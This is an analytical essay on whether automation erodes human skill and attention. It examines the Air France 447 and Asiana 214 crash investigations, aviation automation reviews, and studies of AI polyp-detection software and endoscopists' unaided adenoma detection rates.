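Accident investigators can study crews who had no idea anything was about to go wrong. Two crashes come up most often in arguments about automation and pilots' skill. On Air France flight 447, the autopilot switched itself off and the crew lost control. On Asiana flight 214, the pilots thought an automatic system was holding their speed when it wasn't.

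### Air France 447

The Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. Less than four hours later it was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet, at night and in slight turbulence. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. The BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, published its final report in July 2012, after searchers had recovered the flight recorders from the seabed.

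An airliner measures its speed with Pitot probes, small tubes that face into the airflow. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes, so the measured speeds no longer agreed, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight controls also changed to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle (the angle of attack), and pilots recover by lowering the nose.

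| Time since the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The aircraft rolls right. The co-pilot who is flying takes control and pulls the nose up |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The left speed display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning begins. The flying pilot selects maximum thrust and pulls up |
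| About 1 minute | All the speed displays agree again, and the aircraft then peaks at about 38,000 feet |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. It then became misleading, because the computers reject angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed is below 60 knots, which also silences the warning. The aircraft had stalled so deeply that this happened repeatedly. When the pilot correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice he seems to have responded by pulling up, and the warning stopped.

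The BEA attributed the pilot's first, excessive movements to surprise, made worse by a lack of practical training in flying at high altitude and unfamiliar control behaviour. It could not establish why he kept pulling up. He may have been absorbed in levelling the wings, or have feared flying too fast. The crew got little help from the cockpit displays, which showed no message that the speed readings disagreed. The flight director's cue also disappeared and reappeared, and at times it indicated that the nose should go up. The other co-pilot noticed the climb and told him to descend, but could not easily see what he was doing with his sidestick.

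Neither co-pilot had ever practised hand-flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. They had experienced stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions at about 10,000 feet, where they knew the warning was coming. Routine flights could not give them practice in hand-flying at high altitude. Above 29,000 feet, aircraft may fly as little as 1,000 feet apart vertically, and airlines require the autopilot to maintain that separation (U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, 2016).

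The BEA's findings on training suggest that pilots had never learned to fly the aircraft manually at high altitude. This looks more like never-skilling than loss of skill, because the autopilot had always done the job. People often cite the crash as proof that airline pilots have forgotten how to fly, but the BEA did not conclude that.

The report gives the popular claim some support. The BEA wrote that training practices limited pilots' ability "to acquire or maintain basic airmanship skills", which covers losing skills as well as failing to learn them. An internal Air France safety review had also found that the flying of long-haul pilots, and of pilots trained from scratch for the airline, was sometimes poor. The more experienced co-pilot had made two landings in the previous 30 days and the captain three, about as few as the long-haul captains in Haslbeck's simulator study. But none of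 this evidence compares the crew's skills with their own skills earlier in their careers, so it can't show a decline.

The BEA also examined other flights that had lost their speed readings in cruise. Those crews didn't carry out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed either, and almost all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. They survived, so these two lapses can't explain the crash by themselves. But because other crews made the same mistakes, it is unlikely that the two Air France pilots were simply unusually bad. Airbus, Air France and the regulators had considered the risk under control, partly because none of the known cases involved a large departure from the flight path.

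### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the approach in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014). The pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that made the aircraft start to climb towards the higher altitude set on the control panel. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode called "hold", in which it does not move the levers to control speed. None of the pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

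The aircraft sank below the correct descent path and slowed below its target speed. The pilot pulled the nose up to get back to the path, which slowed the aircraft further. According to AIN's *Asiana 214*, an account in the aviation press, a low-speed alert sounded about 11 seconds before impact. Four seconds later an instructor in the right-hand seat pushed the thrust levers forward, but by then the aircraft could not climb away.

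The NTSB blamed the crew's handling of the descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and the late decision to abandon the landing. It also found that Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had not explained the automation well enough. Its acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said the crew had "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted" (Military Aerospace, *NTSB*, 2014).

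Asiana 214 is therefore better evidence about monitoring than about lost flying skill. The airspeed was displayed throughout, and the pilots could have prevented the crash by checking it early enough and adding thrust. Not checking a system that nearly always works fits the definition of complacency. But the pilots also misunderstood what the system was doing, and pilots who believe the autothrottle is controlling the speed have less reason to check it. Better hand-flying practice might have helped indirectly, by making regular airspeed checks more habitual.

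### The 2013 review

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013) did not include either crash among its cases. This group of American regulators, airlines, manufacturers, pilots and researchers analysed 26 accidents and 20 major incidents from around the world, all with final reports available by July 2009. It also examined 734 incident reports, mostly from pilots, and data from 9,155 ordinary flights on which trained observers had recorded problems and how the crew dealt with them.

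| Factor | Share of the 26 accidents |
|---|---|
| Manual handling error | Over 60% |
| Poor coordination between the pilots | Over 60% |
| Pilots "out of the control loop" and unready to take over | Over 50% |
| Too much confidence in automation | About 25% |
| Wrong automation mode selected | 27% |
| Equipment malfunction | 15% |

An accident can appear in several rows. The group coded what the original investigators wrote and did not reinvestigate the accidents. Because there were only 26 accidents, each one changes a percentage by almost four points.

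The figure for manual handling is easy to misread because the group's definition covered wrong flap settings, missed taxiways and failing to stop before a runway, as well as poor control of speed and height. A pilot who flies very well by hand could make several of these errors. The category also doesn't distinguish pilots who have lost a skill from those who never had it or were tired that day.

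The group interviewed eleven airlines and other operators, six manufacturers and a training organisation. Almost all of them raised a possible decline in manual skill, but few had direct evidence, because hardly anyone collects data on it. The review shows that handling errors are common in accidents and that people in the industry are worried, but not that pilots fly worse than they used to.

The observed flights provide better evidence on attention. Crews often skipped or shortened cross-checks of data they had entered into the flight computer, and this rarely affected the flight. The working group suggests that the systems had become so reliable that crews saw little benefit in checking. This is what we would expect from the first section's argument about reliable automation, and the evidence comes from working pilots on real flights. Skipping the checks may be a sensible use of a busy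 crew's time, but it is dangerous on the rare flight where the entry is wrong.

Crews also had trouble understanding the automation. In the observers' written accounts of flights, pilots' use of modes contributed to more than 40% of the poor or marginal ratings for handling automation during climb and descent. Crews sometimes became confused even when they announced each mode change aloud, as the rules required. The crews who avoided confusion worked out in advance what a mode would do.

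### What airlines knew about hand flying

Three years later, the Office of Inspector General audited how well the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was overseeing these skills. Its staff visited nine airlines chosen at random from 81. Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but nobody had analysed industry data to check the figure. Only two of the nine airlines had studied how much their pilots used the autopilot.

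Two airlines discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. One allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, and its managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them. Simulator training did not clearly make up for the lack of practice. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes stated how long pilots had to fly by hand, and one pilot who conducted tests for the FAA said most candidates turned on the autopilot as soon as they could. Only five of the 19 simulator training plans that the auditors reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring.

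The audit examined paperwork and policy, so it isn't evidence of how well pilots flew. An instructor can teach monitoring every day even if the training plan never uses the word. But the audit shows that in 2016 neither the regulator nor most of these airlines could have detected a decline in hand-flying skill. The FAA agreed to define pilots' monitoring duties but not to develop the performance measures the auditors wanted, and it pointed to new training rules due to take effect later in the decade.

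### Flights that leave no report

Accident reports record automation's failures but few of its successes, because investigators study flights that went wrong. If an autopilot keeps a tired crew on course, or an automatic protection stops a pilot from stalling the aircraft, usually nobody writes a report.

The invented example below shows how badly this can mislead. In both columns, investigators examine ten crashes and correctly attribute six to skills that pilots had lost through using automation.

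| | Automation prevents many crashes | Automation prevents none |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes there would have been without automation | 40 | 4 |
| Crashes that automation prevents | 36 | 0 |
| Crashes from lost skill | 6 | 6 |
| Crashes that investigators see | 10 | 10 |

Suppose automation has cut crashes from 40 to 10 in one case and raised them from 4 to 10 in another. The investigators' files would look the same in both cases, attributing 60% of the crashes to lost skill. However carefully they investigated the ten crashes, they couldn't tell which case was true, because the difference lies in flights that landed safely.

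For the same reason, someone who read only the accident reports would underestimate how often equipment fails and how often pilots deal with it. Malfunctions featured in only 15% of the accidents the working group reviewed, but in more than half of the major incidents, which mostly ended well because the crew coped. Observers recorded a malfunction on 20% of ordinary flights. Only one flight in ten went exactly as the crew had first entered it in the computer, so pilots also adjusted the plan on the rest.

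Ordinary flights can also show how often a supposed cause of accidents is present without an accident following. An approach is unstabilised if the aircraft's speed, height or descent rate is outside set limits near the ground, as on Asiana 214. Of the unstabilised approaches that observers recorded, 87% ended in a normal landing and another 10% in a safe landing that broke some limit, such as touching down slightly too far along the runway. In the remaining 3% the crew abandoned the landing, as the rules generally require. An unstabilised approach is still a good reason to abandon the landing, but crews that continue will nearly always land safely, and may wrongly conclude that continuing is safe enough.

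Some studies select their cases even more narrowly. The Office of Inspector General cites a 1994 NTSB study that found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 airline accidents (84%). The NTSB had chosen accidents in which the crew's actions played a part, so a high share of crew errors was almost inevitable. Leonidov counts 73 cases of loss of control in flight from 2010 to 2024 and attributes 41 of them (56%) partly to weak manual flying. But Leonidov's category of weak manual flying includes noticing the aircraft's condition too late, which is a failure of attention. Leonidov acknowledges that the effect of lost skill on accident rates is hard to isolate.

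A better comparison would cover every flight on which the automation disconnected unexpectedly, including those that landed safely, and test whether crews with less recent practice controlled the aircraft less well. The BEA took a small step in this direction by examining other flights with blocked probes. Airlines already record the necessary flight data, but the working group found that many were reluctant to share safety data, particularly after pilots' confidential reports ended up in a lawsuit.

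### The fall in accident rates

Flying has become much safer while cockpits have become more automated. The working group reports that the fatality rate in American commercial aviation fell by 83% under a safety programme that ran from 1998 to 2007, and that by 2013 the accident rate was the lowest ever. If automation were seriously eroding pilots' skills, one might expect crashes to have become more common.

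The fall limits how pessimistic anyone can reasonably be, because other improvements have so far more than made up for any harm from lost skill. Automation was only one of those improvements. The working group also credits more reliable engines, better simulators, training in teamwork, and systems that warn of high ground and nearby aircraft. There is no record of the same years without automation to compare against, so we can't tell how much each improvement contributed.

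A falling accident rate can also hide a loss of skill. Suppose that better equipment and procedures would have cut fatal crashes from 100 a decade to 15, but lost skill added five. The record would show a fall from 100 to 20, even though lost skill caused a quarter of the remaining crashes. The loss would be even harder to see if the automation rarely failed, since pilots would rarely need the skill. The working group warns that having so few accidents also makes it hard to show that a new safety measure is worth its cost.

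### One pilot in the cruise

What the second pilot contributes became a practical question when manufacturers and airlines began considering flights with one pilot at the controls during cruise. Two pilots would still handle take-off and landing, but one could sleep in between. EASA, the European regulator, commissioned a study of this idea and of flying with a single pilot throughout. The resulting risk assessment is Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs*.

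AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports the researchers' conclusion that, with current cockpits, equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists unsolved risks, including a lone pilot falling ill or becoming drowsy, and having no colleague to cross-check their actions. The study also considered the grogginess of a pilot who has to help just after waking. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, whose members' jobs depend on the outcome, welcomes the conclusion and argues that automation can't replace the second pilot.

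Airlines have no record of flying passengers in large jets with one pilot, so there were no accident rates to compare, and the people proposing the change had to show that it was safe. The finding that equal safety had not been shown does not prove that one pilot would be more dangerous. AIN says in its headline that the regulator is pausing its research, which fits the finding better than AFM's claim that the regulator has ruled the idea out. The finding could change if the cockpit were redesigned.

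Air France 447 can support either side of this dispute. The second co-pilot noticed the climb that the flying pilot had missed, and a lone pilot would not have that kind of check. But two pilots were awake and at the controls, and they still failed to recover the aircraft. The case is a poor guide either way, because investigators seldom see flights on which a colleague's remark solved the problem.

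### What pilots and clinicians say

Surveys can reach people who have never had an accident. In a 2011 Boeing survey of airline pilots around the world, which the working group cites, 61% said they had repeatedly struggled with the flight management computer in their first six months on their current aircraft, and only 25% said their training had prepared them adequately for it. While 99% thought monitoring and cross-checking were important, 47% said their regular training explicitly covered how to detect and manage errors.

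Pilots can report reasonably well what their training covered, but they are less reliable judges of how well they would fly without automation, because they seldom have to do so. Gillen's 30 pilots were confident before a simulator test in which their average grades fell below the licence standard. The Office of Inspector General reports that 80% of them had said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet, and treats the result as a sign that pilots overestimate their skill. But the pilots may have described their habits accurately. Flying by hand usually means following the flight director's cues, which the test removed, so many hours of practice with the cues may have given them false confidence about flying without them.

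Lenharo reports that in a survey of American health workers published in June 2026, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians were worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The concern is widespread, but these figures don't show how many clinicians have lost skills, or even how many use AI enough to lose them. Some physicians may be worried about the next ten years, or may be reacting to coverage of the Polish colonoscopy study.

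The doctors who worry most about losing a skill could even be the ones who have best kept it. An anxious doctor may practise deliberately, while a colleague who has stopped practising may feel no concern until the software fails. If both happen often, a hospital that used the survey to decide who needed training would pick the wrong people. The only way to find out is to measure how the surveyed doctors perform without the tool.

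## Doctors' unaided performance after AI tools arrive

Colonoscopy clinics are a convenient place to measure how doctors perform without AI. Many already track how often each doctor finds an adenoma, and they can keep working with the AI switched off for a day.

### How the detection software works

In a colonoscopy, the doctor guides a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then withdraws it slowly, looking for polyps (growths on the bowel wall) and removing any that might become cancer. With computer-aided detection, the camera's picture also goes to a neural network trained to recognise the shape and structure of polyps. The network draws a box on the screen around anything suspicious, and the doctor decides whether it is a polyp.

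Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors miss about 26% of adenomas in a single colonoscopy. Some are hidden by the bowel's folds and never appear on the screen, while others appear but the doctor doesn't recognise them. Detection software can only help with polyps that appear on the screen, so a good search still depends on how carefully the doctor moves the camera.

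Patients of doctors with higher adenoma detection rates are less likely to develop or die of bowel cancer later. Guidelines recommend a rate of at least 25%. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found an adenoma in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI software and 36.7% without it.

Many of the extra adenomas found with the software are tiny. In the randomised trial *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (2026), the software made little difference to how often doctors found advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer. No randomised trial has yet shown that the software prevents cancers, according to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*. Patients of doctors with high detection rates may be better protected mainly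 because those doctors search carefully, and software that points out tiny adenomas could raise the rate without making anyone search more carefully. This matters less for measuring deskilling, because the rate in unaided colonoscopies still depends on the doctor's own search.

### The Polish study

*Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025). The study took place at four Polish clinics that introduced AI detection software in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The software switched itself on or off according to the date, so doctors had AI on only some days.

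The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. Budzyń and colleagues compared the doctors' unaided colonoscopies in the three months before the software arrived with those in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after it arrived, while the doctors were getting used to it.

| | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma |
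|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

The 95% confidence interval for the fall in unaided detection runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. After adjustment for differences in the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). That would lower a doctor's detection rate from 28.4% to about 21.5%.

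The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change, and the doctors found six cancers before the AI tools arrived and eight after, so most of the missing adenomas were probably small. But advanced adenomas and cancers are so rare that the study could easily have missed a moderate decline in how often doctors found them.

The fall in adenoma detection rates was uneven. One clinic's rate went from 39.7% to 27.6%, while another's went from 21.7% to 20.9%. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. If both groups had kept their old rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, and the five women account for roughly two thirds of that shortfall. There is no obvious reason why software would affect women so much more.

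Budzyń and colleagues suggest that results may have fallen furthest at the best clinics because of regression to the mean, in which an unusually good result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. This could explain why results fell more for some clinics or doctors than for others. It explains the overall fall less well, because nobody picked these clinics for their good results that autumn.

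### Other explanations for the fall

Because the trial switched the AI on and off by date, the comparison between AI days and non-AI days is reasonably fair. The switching doesn't help with comparing results from before and after the software arrived. To make that comparison fair, the study would have needed similar clinics that never got the software.

On 1 January 2022, the same winter the software arrived, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme for the year. The clinics used the free capacity for people on their waiting lists, and colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas.

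The differences between patients that Budzyń and colleagues recorded are too small to explain much of the fall in adenoma detection. The median age fell from 62 to 59, which suggests that the share of patients aged 60 or over fell by perhaps five percentage points. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of these patients and 14.8% of younger ones, so the change in age would lower the overall rate by only about one percentage point. The share of men rose, which should have raised the rate, since men have more adenomas. But when the researchers adjusted for patient differences, they treated everyone under 60 as the same age, and for 37% of patients the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown. A patient difference could explain the whole fall only if it was something the clinics didn't record.

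The doctors may also have worked faster. A doctor who withdraws the camera faster sees less of the bowel wall, but the study had no data on withdrawal times, which Zhou considers an important omission.

Detection with the AI on was also lower than the old unaided rate. Write s for the share of colonoscopies done with AI. The clinics' overall detection rate after the software arrived is then

25.3s + 22.4(1 − s) = 22.4 + 2.9s.

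AI was used in 53% of sessions, and the overall detection rate was 24.0%. Using it for every patient would have raised the rate only to 25.3%, so no mix of aided and unaided sessions could have restored the earlier rate of 28.4%. If the software caused the whole fall, these clinics would have found more adenomas without ever installing it.

The detection rate was 28.4% before the AI arrived and 25.3% afterwards on days when the AI was on. Attributing this drop to deskilling is a much stronger claim than saying that doctors get worse when the AI is off. Busier clinics or different patients would explain the pattern more simply, because they would lower detection on all days, while the AI still helped on the days it was on. Deskilling could produce the same pattern if doctors had begun to search less carefully every day. The drop could also be due to chance, since the adjusted odds ratio was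 0.80, with a confidence interval from 0.63 to 1.02.

### Lost skill or lost attention

Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over 28 years, especially since the doctors still did almost half their colonoscopies without AI. In Tatel and Ackerman's review, skills took longer than that to fade by half even when people had stopped using them completely.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when they had detection software, and another in which people reading mammograms found less when they expected AI support. If doctors kept these habits on days without AI, the problem would be closer to complacency than to deskilling, and their detection should recover soon after the software was permanently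 removed.

The Norwegian trial in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI software. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm what the polyp is.

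| | Before | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided performance changed significantly. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio comparing after with before was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the trial can't exclude a fairly large loss. The software also didn't help these doctors while they had it. They may have largely ignored it, in which case they had little chance to become dependent on it.

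The less experienced doctors benefited from the software, but their last phase came about 17 months after their first. They should have improved with practice in that time, which could hide any loss of skill from using the software. Three of them also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

The Norwegian and Polish results can both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues think any loss may be temporary. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in a leading endoscopy journal, reports that the Polish fall followed the withdrawal of AI and was worst among less experienced doctors, but the clinics had not withdrawn AI and all the doctors were experienced.

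### Three years at a Japanese hospital

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues studied a hospital in Yokohama that installed detection software in half of its colonoscopy rooms (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, 2025). The study ran from January 2021 to December 2023 and involved 53 doctors, according to the journal's *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). They matched 2,356 patients from rooms with the software to 2,356 similar patients from rooms without it.

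Misawa, Kudo and colleagues (2025) reported at a conference, in *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection*, that doctors found adenomas in 40.5% of patients with the software and 32.4% without it. To look for changes in skill, the team tracked the unaided colonoscopies over time using a cumulative sum, a running score that moves one way when a doctor finds an adenoma and the other way when they don't. A lasting change in performance changes the slope of this score.

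Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software arrived got better at unaided detection over the three years. Those who started below 25% showed no significant change. Neither group got worse, which is some reassurance about long-term use.

Every doctor had access to the software, so the study can't show how they would have developed without it. The strong doctors might have improved as much or more through three years of ordinary practice. The weaker doctors might have improved too, in which case their lack of improvement with the software would be a loss. The editorial also points out that the research team included developers of the software.

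Two British doctors, Henry and East (2026), drew a more worrying conclusion from the same data in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*. They noted that high-grade adenomas and invasive cancers were more common in the group without AI, and suggested that the software distracts doctors from dangerous growths with trivial ones. The Japanese researchers' *Reply to Henry and East* gave the rates of high-grade adenomas as 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it, and of invasive cancers as 1.8% and 0.7%.

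These percentages are hard to interpret. The reply also gives counts of 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it. With 2,356 patients in each group, that would be 3.4% and 3.1%, almost no difference. The published percentages are probably shares of all the growths doctors found. If so, software that finds many extra small adenomas would lower the percentage of serious ones even if doctors missed no serious ones.

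The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss, with 31 in the group without AI and 16 in the group with it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. The researchers argue that doctors should have seen these cancers with or without AI, because they averaged 20.6 mm across, and that the patients in the two groups probably differed in some way that the matching missed. This is plausible, since a 2 cm cancer is hard to overlook. But if the matching failed for cancer, it may also have failed for adenomas, and the study's reassuring results depend partly on the same matching.

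The reply cites the Polish research and a retrospective study by Takasu and colleagues on the benefits and drawbacks of introducing AI. It concludes that the studies differ too much in their periods, patients and methods to settle whether deskilling happens.

### Doctors who trained with the software

Never-skilling should be most visible in doctors who had AI from the start. Orzeszko and colleagues compared six doctors in Poland, three trained with detection software and three without it. Each had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies each doctor did without AI after training.

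The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others, which is the opposite of never-skilling. The AI-trained doctors also found more serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can become cancer (12.5% against 7.1%), and took about a minute longer to withdraw the camera. Orzeszko and colleagues think that these doctors learned to examine the bowel more thoroughly because of the frequent alerts during training.

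The result is less certain than the sample of 6,000 patients suggests, because the comparison is between three doctors and three others. Even if every AI-trained doctor had outperformed every conventionally trained one, that ordering would arise by chance one time in 20. Nobody randomly assigned the trainees to the software, and detection rates vary widely among trainees, from 14% to 36% in research that Orzeszko and colleagues cite.

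### The American veterans' study

The largest study of the software in ordinary practice comes from the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for American military veterans. In *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) compare 42 randomly selected facilities that received the software with 97 others, using data from more than 334,000 colonoscopies.

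| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities with the software | 50.7% | 54.9% |
| Facilities without it | 51.8% | 51.1% |

Adenoma detection rose by 4.2 percentage points where the software was available and fell by 0.7 elsewhere, so the software's effect was probably about five points. This is strong evidence of a benefit, and it counts against reading the Polish figures to mean that clinics generally find fewer adenomas after installing AI.

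The VA study doesn't show whether the doctors lost skill, because the researchers had no record of which colonoscopies used AI. In a survey of 124 of the doctors, about three quarters reported using it in more than 80% of screening and follow-up colonoscopies, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. If the doctors used AI in 85% of all colonoscopies and their unaided detection rate stayed at 50.7%, their aided rate must have been 55.6% to give the overall 54.9%. If their unaided rate instead fell by six points, as in Poland, their aided rate must have been 56.7%. Both cases give the same overall rate, so a serious loss of skill could go unnoticed as long as the AI was usually on.

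Dominitz and colleagues accept that the effect on skill "remains undetermined". Dominitz compares the software to blind-spot indicators in cars, which may make drivers more accident-prone when driving without them but may also prevent accidents.

### A trial that could measure lost skill

A better trial would randomly assign doctors to use AI for different lengths of time, then test them without it alongside doctors who had never used it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) describe such a design in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed, only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they use the algorithm.

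They define the skilling effect at a given time as

(average result without AI today, after using it on every earlier case) − (average result without AI today, after never using it).

A negative value means deskilling, and a positive one means that people learned from using the tool. Both results come from the same date, so a change in season or caseload affects them equally.

In their design, the stepped double wedge, some doctors always use AI, some never do, some start late and some stop early. The start and stop dates are staggered. A simplified version with four months would look like this.

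| Doctors | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Never | No AI | No AI | No AI | No AI |
| Late start | No AI | No AI | AI | AI |
| Early stop | AI | AI | No AI | No AI |

Suppose all the doctors found adenomas in 33% of patients before the trial. In month 3, the early-stop doctors find them in 26% and the doctors who have never used AI in 30%. A before-and-after study of the early-stop doctors would show a seven-point loss. But the doctors who never used AI also fell by three points, so three of the seven points came from something else, such as different patients, and the skilling effect is −4 points. Comparing the late-start doctors in month 3 with those who always use AI would show whether the tool becomes more or less useful as doctors get used to it.

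Most trials of detection software, such as MASAI in breast screening, randomise patients instead of doctors. If the same doctors treat both groups, their results in the unaided group may not show how they would perform if they had never had the tool. In Poland, the detection rate was 2.9 percentage points higher on days with AI than on days without it, but 3.1 points lower than the 28.4% recorded before the software was installed. If the earlier rate is the right comparison, installing the software did harm. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this problem may have exaggerated the benefit in earlier trials. Zhou replies that this depends on whether the doctors in each trial's unaided group had already been using AI.

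The trial would need a lot of doctors. Detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% with 80% probability takes about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each group, even if all doctors are equally good. In Norway, the six experienced doctors' rates ranged from 12% to 37% before they had AI. Measuring each doctor's unaided rate beforehand would help, but a few doctors with unusual results could still skew the results of a small trial. Wang and Baiocchi also assume that one doctor's use of AI doesn't affect another's decisions. If colleagues pick up habits from each other, randomising whole clinics would be safer.

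Testing doctors repeatedly without AI would help distinguish lapses of attention from lost skill. If they detect few adenomas in the first week without AI but a normal number a month later, they had probably stopped searching carefully and then resumed. If detection stays low for months, they have more likely lost some ability to recognise adenomas. Researchers could also show every doctor the same recorded colonoscopies to remove differences between patients, although this wouldn't test how well a doctor moves the camera.

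Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works with and without AI in a random order. These trials need fewer doctors because they compare each doctor's performance with AI to the same doctor's performance without it, but using AI first may affect how a doctor later performs unaided. A separate group that never uses AI avoids this problem, but such groups are becoming harder to find. The Veterans Health Administration had one at its 97 comparison facilities, then used the study's results to justify buying the software for all of them.

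## Experiments and rules meant to preserve attention and skill

Few airlines or hospitals will give up automation that works, so most remedies try to keep people attentive and skilled while they use it. Psychologists have tested several remedies for inattention in the laboratory, but the remedies for lost skill are mostly recommendations.

### Giving the task back for ten minutes

People doing several tasks at once soon stop checking an automated routine that behaves predictably. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, tested whether a short period of manual work would help. For three 30-minute sessions, participants did a tracking task and managed fuel while an automated routine monitored the engines. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine task for ten minutes, while in another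 group only those who had been monitoring the routine poorly did so. In the control groups, the task stayed automated throughout.

All the groups caught few of the routine's failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that did the ten minutes of manual work caught significantly more afterwards.

The schedule left only about 40 minutes to measure the benefit of taking over the task, so we can't tell whether it lasts for days. The reason for the improvement is also unclear. Doing the task may have reminded people what a failure looks like, or the change of routine may have made them more alert, in which case a short break might work as well.

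Giving the task back only to inattentive people saves effort, but requires identifying them. That was easy in the laboratory, where the routine failed often. If a real system fails once a year, identifying them would require artificial failures for operators to detect.

### Letting trainees see the automation fail

An instructor can warn trainees that automation sometimes fails, or can let them see it fail. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared the two approaches with 24 engineering students, who supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. A computer aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid missed two of the ten faults during training.

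In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail in training. When the aid later missed another fault, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second overlooked it. The first group had evidently learned more from one real failure than from the warning.

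Finally, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. Students who had seen the aid miss faults watched for further misses but trusted its diagnoses as much as before. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, in which the aid gave false diagnoses during training. Those trainees checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but apparently paid no more attention than others while the aid was silent. Trainees therefore seem to need experience of each kind of failure.

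Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), tested 88 students with a similar aid. It gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave all of them a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of the 44 students who had received the earlier one followed it, compared with nine of the other 44. Of these 11, five had looked at all the information needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, but four of those five seem not to have taken it in properly. Requiring people to check more won't prevent mistakes made by looking at information without taking it in.

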